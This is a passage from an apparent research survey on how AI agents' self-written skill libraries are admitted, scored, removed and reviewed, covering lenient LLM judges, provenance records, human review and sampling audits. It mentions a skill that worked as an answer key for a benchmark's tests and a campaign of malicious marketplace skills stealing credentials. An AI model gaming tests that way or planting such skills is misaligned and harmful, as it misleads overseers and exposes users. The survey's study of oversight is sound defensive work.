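Ratchet also removes individual skills according to how the agent does when it uses them. It has almost no admission check. When three failures share a pattern, a model writes a skill meant to prevent them, and the skill enters the library after checks on its format, length and similarity to existing skills. From then on, the system keeps a score for it:

score = (successes − failures) / runs that used the skill.

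Once a skill has at least 100 runs, the system removes it if its score is −0.10 or lower, which means the agent succeeded in at most 45% of those runs. The library holds at most 50 active skills. When it is full, a new skill replaces the lowest-scoring one.

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on the same system, reports that the system raised Claude Opus 4.7's success on 40 held-out programming tasks from about 26% to 58% over 100 rounds. Without skills, the score barely changed. Another version of the system removed a skill after only 20 runs if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. The library shrank to two active skills, and the agent finished slightly worse than it started.

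These results show that removing skills on too little evidence does harm. They are weaker evidence that removal helps, because no experiment tested the system without it. Two other parts of the system clearly mattered. The gain fell from 33 points to 8 when the system used the top search result instead of letting a model choose one skill or none. It fell to 19 when the system had no fixed guide on how to write skills.

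The score also ignores how well the agent would have done without the skill. Suppose the agent solves 25% of some hard tasks alone and 40% with a skill. The skill helps a lot, but it scores −0.20, so the system removes it. Another skill that lowers the success rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60% scores +0.20 and stays. The paper lists as a limitation that the score measures correlation, not causation, but this also undermines its mathematical guarantee that the library can't pull performance far below the level without skills. The proof assumes that the score estimates the difference a skill makes, but the formula never subtracts the success rate without the skill. Even if the assumption held, the guarantee at the paper's settings would allow a fall of 35 percentage points, which is more than the starting level of 26%.

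*SkillMentor* (2026) uses a much more lenient removal rule. It admits a skill if the agent's score improves by more than 0.5 when the agent retries the task that led to the skill, and removes the skill if its success rate in later use drops below 5%. Because the retry uses the same task, only the removal rule can catch an overfit skill, and that rule would keep a skill that fails 90% of the time.

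The better fix is to withhold each skill at random from some of the tasks where the agent would have used it, and compare results with and without it. The choice should be random because an agent left to decide may use a skill mostly for hard tasks, which would make the skill look worse than it is. This method extends the replay to real tasks that the agent has to do anyway. If the system withholds a skill from one task in five, detecting a five-point loss takes about 3,900 tasks under the same assumptions as before. That is realistic only for heavily used skills, but those can also do the most harm.

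### What a gain of zero means

Equal success rates with and without a skill can mean either that the model no longer needs the skill or that the agent fails both ways. Wang and colleagues call skills in the second case *uncovered*. They tested a published rule that removes a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero, using one task per skill. For each of four models, the rule removed more than half of the uncovered skills along with those the model no longer needed.

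They recommend removing a skill only when the model scores at least 80% on the skill's task without it. A high score might mean the task was too easy to need the skill, so they also require that another model do better on the task with the skill than without it. They keep uncovered skills and mark them for repair.

The choice of rule made little measurable difference to the agent's performance. On 81 SkillsBench tasks, deleting the 31 skills chosen by a pass-or-fail version of the published rule lowered performance by 0.6 points, with an interval from a 1.7-point gain to a 3.1-point loss. Deleting the 18 chosen by the recommended rule had no detectable effect either, while deleting every skill lowered performance by 19.1 points. For a private library, distinguishing between reasons for removal is therefore mainly useful for keeping accurate records. A skill can be taken out of use because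 the model can do the task alone or because nothing available works, but only the second reason shows that the agent still lacks an ability.

The evidence also stops being reliable when the model changes. When the researchers applied the 80% threshold to four models, 37% of skills got conflicting verdicts. Depending on the model and the rule, 19 to 32% of the skills removed for one model were useful to another. A library that serves several models needs to track each skill's status separately for each model, and a model upgrade is a reason to retest removed skills.

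### A judge that passes failures

All of these removal rules depend on knowing which runs failed. Ratchet used trusted tests to identify them, but many tasks have no such tests, so a model has to judge the result. A later version of the Ratchet paper is subtitled *How Reliable Must an LLM Judge Be to Retire a Skill?*, and the removal rule itself is enough to work out a rough answer.

Take a skill that really works in 20% of runs:

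| Judge | Apparent success rate | Score | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20% | −0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong on 35% of successes and 35% of failures | 41% | −0.18 | Yes |
| Right on all successes, passes 35% of failures | 48% | −0.04 | No |

The second judge makes more mistakes than the third, but its mistakes partly cancel out. The third judge's mistakes all favor the skill, which puts the skill's measured success rate at 48%, above the 45% limit for removal. Collecting more runs wouldn't help, because the measured rate would stay near 48%. If the judge passed more than 45% of failures, even a skill that never worked would stay in the library.

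Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in experiments reported in *The Blind Curator*. They deliberately added errors to the verdicts of a grader that always gave the same verdict on the same result, mainly in report-writing tasks, with a second test on code. Removal still worked when the errors went equally in both directions. When the errors let failures pass, removal stopped at a sharp threshold, and no amount of data could restart it. Only graders that almost never passed a failure were safe across all settings.

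Realistic judges can easily cross that threshold. Even with its refined inspection procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46% of the failed runs in SkillTV-Bench, which is just enough to disable Ratchet's rule completely. With the Universal Verifier, which passed 8% of failed runs in its second test, the rule would still work for most bad skills. The rate also varies by task because, as Chen and colleagues found, a judge without a reference answer can grade a task only about as well as it can solve it.

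A builder may not notice that the system has stopped removing skills for poor results. In the experiments, the quality of the agent's work held steady except where the false passes also cut off the supply of new skills, which this kind of system writes from failures. The limit on library size also hides the problem, because each new skill pushes out an old one, so removals still appear in the log. Counting skills removed for poor results separately from those removed to make room makes the problem easier to notice.

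The researchers recommend testing the judge before using it, by planting defects in results and counting how many it passes. This takes little effort and will expose a very lenient judge. But planted defects can make a judge look more accurate than it is, as they did with the code critics, so the test should also include real failures by the same agent.

If the judge passes a known share *a* of failures and no successes fail, the builder can correct for it:

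true success rate = (apparent rate − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For the third judge, this gives (0.48 − 0.35) / 0.65, or 20%, and the system would remove the skill. The correction works only if the judge is equally lenient toward every skill, but a judge that overlooks one particular mistake will be most lenient toward the skills that make it.

### Records that make removal possible

Somebody who finds a bad skill needs to know which other skills depend on it. According to Shang and colleagues, existing libraries don't record which skills the model had in view when it wrote a new one, so nobody can trace the descendants later. A small record, saved with each version of a skill, would fill the gap:

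```yaml
skill: commission
version: 2
written_by: model-name-and-version
source_tasks: [task-0412]
skills_read: [total_sales v1]
skills_called: [total_sales v1]
replay: {tasks: 40, passed_with: 31, passed_without: 30}
status: active
```

When someone discovers that `total_sales` stops after twelve rows, a search for `total_sales v1` finds `commission`. If the skill is code, a program can fill in `skills_called` by reading the function. `skills_read` has to come from the log of the session that produced the skill, and it can't be reconstructed later if the system didn't save that log.

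That entry is useful only if it is specific. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as the skills written while it was in the model's context. In the ungated system, every skill was always in context, so all 74 skills written after round 3 would count as descendants of every skill from the first three rounds. Deleting them would amount to restoring the backup. A system that opens skills one at a time can record the few the model read. If the whole library is in the prompt, the best substitute is probably a search for later skills with similar wording.

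A descendant may be sound, or may have corrected its parent's mistake, so suspending it and rerunning the admission check makes more sense than deleting it. The parent should also stay on file. Ratchet marks a removed skill as inactive and hides it from the agent, but never deletes it. It also keeps the evidence, so the skill can return if the removal was a mistake.

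## Whether automated checks replace human review

An agent can write a skill, test it, admit it and later remove it without anybody looking. Whether a builder should allow this depends on which human job the automation replaces, because "human review" can mean at least four things:

- writing the skill, or stating exactly what it has to do
- reading the skill and its tests before admission
- approving risky actions while an agent uses the skill
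- auditing a sample of the library afterward

Research systems mostly admit new skills without human review. In VOYAGER, CoEvoSkills, OpenSkill and Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, a model writes the skills and automated checks decide which to admit, although a person can stand in for VOYAGER's critic. Nobody approves the agents' individual actions either, because the agents work in games and isolated environments where mistakes do little harm.

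People still wrote the benchmark tasks and the ground-truth tests in these experiments, and in CoEvoSkills the results of those tests determined when a skill was finished. An office that copies the method without such tests removes more human judgment than the researchers did.

Companies that run production software still use human review, though less than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where AI came to write about 90% of code changes. At the end of the study, 68% of changes still had at least one human reviewer.

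### What SkillsBench compared

Jiang and colleagues, among others, cite *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that skills curated by people are better than skills agents write for themselves. The paper, published in February, reports results from 7,308 runs on 84 tasks, using seven combinations of model and agent software. Human-curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, to 40.6%, but made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks. Self-generated skills, tested on five of the combinations, lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points.

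*SkillsBench* concludes that effective skills require human expertise, but its experiment can't establish that. The agent was prompted to write one to five skill documents and then solve the task with them. It wrote them in one pass, and they went through no admission check. *SkillFlow* lists SkillsBench as having no skill revision. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the agent wrote its skills after seeing the task and used them at once, so the experiment didn't test whether they would work on other tasks.

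The curated skills, in contrast, went through a lot of review. Contributors submitted 322 candidate tasks with skills. Programs checked the format, ran a reference solution and searched the skills for leaked answers. Maintainers then reviewed the submissions and ran agents with and without the skills, and 86 tasks passed. The comparison therefore changes both the author and the amount of review:

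| Who wrote the skill | No check | Automated check only | Automated check and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | SkillsBench, self-generated | CoEvoSkills, OpenSkill | – |
| A person | – | – | SkillsBench, curated |

The empty cell in the first row matters most to someone building an admission check. To fill it, researchers could take model-written skills that have passed an automated check, have people review a random half, and compare how well the two halves perform on later tasks.

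The 16.2 points also come from favorable conditions. The maintainers wanted tasks that skills made much easier, and they chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, while public skills averaged 6.2.

### Why the revised version shows a bigger loss

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later revised *SkillsBench*, with newer models and 87 tasks. One agent session wrote the self-generated skills using Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing other skills, and a fresh session used them. The pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points on the three combinations tested. Papers quote such different losses from the same benchmark because its versions used different models, tasks and methods of writing the skills.

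The researchers examined some runs with extreme results to find out what had gone wrong:

- In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. Bad advice can't have caused the failures among those runs.
- In one Claude Code run, writing the skill took so long that the agent never produced a solution.
- One skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimeters, so the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption.
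- The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact items the ground-truth tests would look for, so it was an answer key for one task.

A trial run before admission would have exposed the first two problems. It might not have exposed the third if the same model had also written the test. But the people who wrote the ground-truth test had also left room for more than one interpretation, and ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the test to accept answers based on millimeters as well.

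None of this shows how well skill-creator works when a person reviews its drafts. The SkillsBench experiment ran it unattended, and CoEvoSkills used an automated version for comparison.

Human curation doesn't guarantee a useful skill either. In the February results, one curated skill package lowered the pass rate on its task by 39.3 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the revised version, the largest loss was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues found that some curated skills pushed agents toward a correct but heavy method when a simpler one would have worked. A reviewer might well approve such a skill because everything in it is true, so a skill written by a person still needs a replay.

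### People can't read everything

In June 2025, the company in He and colleagues' study set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
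|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that is harder to maintain. A function like `total_sales` could return believable but wrong totals for months without anyone reverting it.

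Using coding agents doesn't necessarily reduce human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents were common. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

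Skill libraries can grow faster than people can review them. Without admission checks, Shang and colleagues' agent wrote 179 skills in five rounds. If each review took 50 minutes, one person would need about 149 hours to review them all, compared with about 31 hours for the 37 skills that passed the automated checks.

### People miss faults too

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model reviewers of code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then paid others from the same pool to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but they caught substantially fewer bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code.

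CriticGPT had an advantage because its training included similar planted bugs. ChatGPT had no such training, and the contractors had been asked to choose bugs that a model sometimes missed. The researchers attribute the gap between the reviewers and the models mostly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models. But models have improved a lot since 2024, so the average paid reviewer has probably fallen further behind on bugs of this kind.

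People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. This is useful because newer AI reviewers still reject a lot of good code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs but rejected 14 to 16% of sound ones when asked to explain their verdicts.

A person can also learn more from an automated review by reading its reasons as well as its verdict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In 18 of the study's 27 rejections of patches labeled correct, the reviewer had found a real defect that was also in the official fix. A builder could send every review that names a defect to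 a person, whatever its verdict.

### How close automatic skills come to curated ones

If skills that pass automated checks worked as well as curated ones, there would be less reason to pay for human review. OpenSkill came close to curated skills on SkillsBench, and *Skill∞* (2026) reports a method that beat them. All its results use the same agent, built on GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
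| Automatically optimized by Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Written with skill-creator | 48.0% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated | 42.9% |

Skill∞'s lead over curated skills depends heavily on one field. The published percentages imply that it had 18 more successes in 415 runs, 13 of them in a single field with five tasks. Curated skills did better in three of the eight fields. Comparing scores across papers can't show whether the lead is general because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, SkillsBench's tasks, instructions and environments have changed between versions.

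Still, the result is strong evidence against the claim that only people can write useful skills. It is weaker evidence about whether automated checks can replace human review, because an average pass rate doesn't show which skills are flawed or how much damage they could do.

### What a person can catch

A model can't reliably check a requirement that nobody has written down. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code with two kinds of bugs. It found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. The other five broke a professional convention, for example by applying a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. Detection rates for these five ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function used the wrong formula to calculate interest rates between known points. In all five runs, Claude flagged the sorting of the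 data but marked the function as correct. Detection rates for reviewers from other model families also ranged from 0 to 100%.

Someone who works with interest rates might spot that mistake quickly, but a programmer from another field probably wouldn't. An accountant may be a better reviewer than a software engineer for the office agent's invoice skills, and it may be more useful for the accountant to review the description than the code. Once the convention is in the description, a test can check that every later version follows it.

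The tests are worth reviewing too. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined how Claude built one codebase. Of all the times Claude wrote code, 7.6% involved an error in a new test and 3.8% an error in new code. The study found these test errors because correct code had failed, so its count would leave out tests that wrongly passed. For a skill with a dozen tests, a reviewer can often read the expected values in a few minutes, and a wrong value may be easier to spot than the line of code that produces it.

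A human reviewer probably shares fewer of the author's mistakes than another model would, so human review can catch flaws that an automated check misses. In the earlier example, half of the 100 candidates are flawed, and the check admits 45 correct skills and 20 flawed ones. If a person then reviews those 65 skills, catches half of the flawed ones and rejects no correct ones, 10 flawed skills remain and pass precision rises from 69% to 82%. At 50 minutes per skill, the review takes about 54 hours. The benefit is smaller if people tend to miss the same flaws as the tests.

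People can also spot side effects that a success check doesn't cover, such as a changed permission. When a skill pays a supplier or moves a robot arm near someone, an organization needs a person who had the authority to stop it and can answer for the decision. This need for accountability holds even if people are no more accurate than models, but it is a poor reason to have someone approve more skills than they can read.

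### Approving actions at run time

An organization can admit a skill automatically and still require a person to approve its actions. Asking a person every time soon becomes impractical. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that busy operators then approve everything without reading it. Metere gives no data for this, but it is consistent with He and colleagues' study, in which approvals without comment increased.

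Metere proposes deciding whether an irreversible action needs approval by how well the skill has been verified. Irreversible actions are those the system can't undo by itself, such as sending an email or deleting a file on someone else's server.

| Level | What the skill needs | When a person approves irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing (the default) | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read it and vouches that it stays within a list of permitted actions | Only for actions outside the list |
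| Tested | It has also passed trials in which agents try to do damage | Only for actions outside the list |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof that it stays within the list | Only for actions outside the list |

(Another part of the paper has the system refuse actions outside the list without asking, which is the safer choice for skills an agent wrote itself.)

This replaces many small human decisions with one careful reading. That reading matters more, because a permission the signer overlooks will go through without anyone being asked. Editing a skill cancels its level, so skills that change every day would keep returning to the default. A builder could have someone review the agent's revisions together once a week.

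The levels limit what a skill may touch but don't measure whether it does its job correctly. To reach the "tested" level, a skill must make only changes that match approved entries in the log, and every entry must match a change. Metere ran 27,000 simulations of this rule without error, but the simulated faults were the four kinds that the rule detects by definition. The rule compares only the action and its target, so a skill with permission to update invoice 1042 passes even if it writes the wrong amount. `total_sales` changes nothing, so it would never trigger an approval request. Approval at run time therefore can't replace a check for correctness.

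### Auditing a random sample

If people can't read every skill, they can still estimate how many admitted skills are flawed. Suppose a reviewer draws 59 skills at random from a large library and finds no flaw in any of them. If 5% of the library were flawed and the reviewer caught every flaw, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048.

Since this is below 5%, the audit supports a flaw rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The sample can be smaller in a small library, where 45 skills out of 100 are enough.

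The calculation changes a lot if the reviewer misses flaws. Suppose a share *p* of the library is flawed and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the flaws. Each sampled skill then has a chance *cp* of being flawed and caught, so the chance of finding nothing in *n* skills is

(1 − *cp*)ⁿ.

If 5% of a library's skills are flawed, a reviewer who catches half of the flaws would still find none in 59 reviews 22% of the time (0.975⁵⁹). With such a reviewer, 59 clean reviews support only a flaw rate below about 10%.

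| Share of flaws the reviewer catches | Upper limit after 59 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to support a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 74 |
| 50% | 9.9% | 119 |
| 25% | 19.8% | 239 |

To estimate the reviewer's catch rate, a builder can mix skills that failed in real use into the audit without telling the reviewer which they are. As with critics, real failures are a better test than planted bugs. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches five could have a true catch rate from about 19% to 81%. Running the skills on ground-truth tests during the audit should raise the catch rate more than asking the reviewer to read more carefully.

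The sample also has to be random. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code-review system, which would normally suggest an error rate below about 2%. Kwon does not use that limit because it assumes that the claims were independent and that someone had fully judged each one. All 178 came from the same eight cases. An audit of the 59 newest skills would have a similar problem if most of them came from a few related tasks.

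Many skill libraries would quickly fail a sampling audit. In OpenSkill's audit, 43% of the candidate skills that passed the verifier were flawed. At that rate, a reviewer who caught every flaw would usually find the first one within two or three skills. Such an audit is therefore most useful once stronger checks have made flaws rare.

A builder who cares more about damage than about the number of flawed skills can sample skill calls instead of skills. The reviewer picks 59 logged calls at random and examines the skill behind each one. If none of those skills is flawed, the reviewer can put an upper limit on the share of calls that go to flawed skills. This method gives more weight to a skill the agent uses every day than to one it has never used.

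### Which skills to send to a person first

A rough estimate of expected harm helps to order the queue:

expected harm = number of uses × chance that the skill is flawed × chance that a flawed skill fails in a given use × cost of each failure.

Suppose agents call a reporting skill 200 times a month. The skill has a 20% chance of being flawed, and if flawed it would fail on half its calls. Each failure costs $20 to fix, so the expected harm is $400 a month. Agents call a payment skill only 10 times a month, and it has a 5% chance of being flawed, but each failure costs $5,000. If it would also fail half the time when flawed, its expected harm is $1,250 a month. A human should therefore review the payment skill first, even though it is more likely to be correct.

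The inputs will often be guesses, but some groups of skills clearly belong near the front:

1. **Skills that do something irreversible or move equipment.** A person should read these before their first real use, along with the log of a test run. This includes payments, messages to customers, deletions, changes to permissions and robot movements near people.
2. **Skills from outside the organization.** Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. Such a skill can do its advertised job perfectly, so a correctness test may not reveal the theft.
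3. **Skills that depend on professional knowledge.** If the model supplied every expected value itself, someone who knows the field should check the description and a few of those values.
4. **Skills that many tasks or other skills use.** `total_sales` belongs here, even though it only reads a file.
5. **Skills that barely passed.** Warning signs include several failed attempts, checks that disagree, and a critic that names a defect but approves the skill anyway.

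Skills that only read data, rarely run and have passed tests with trusted expected values can usually be admitted without individual review, as long as the random audit covers them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer look at. In a skill library, each skill's record can name the last person who read it and the version they read, so anyone can see whether an agent has changed it since then.
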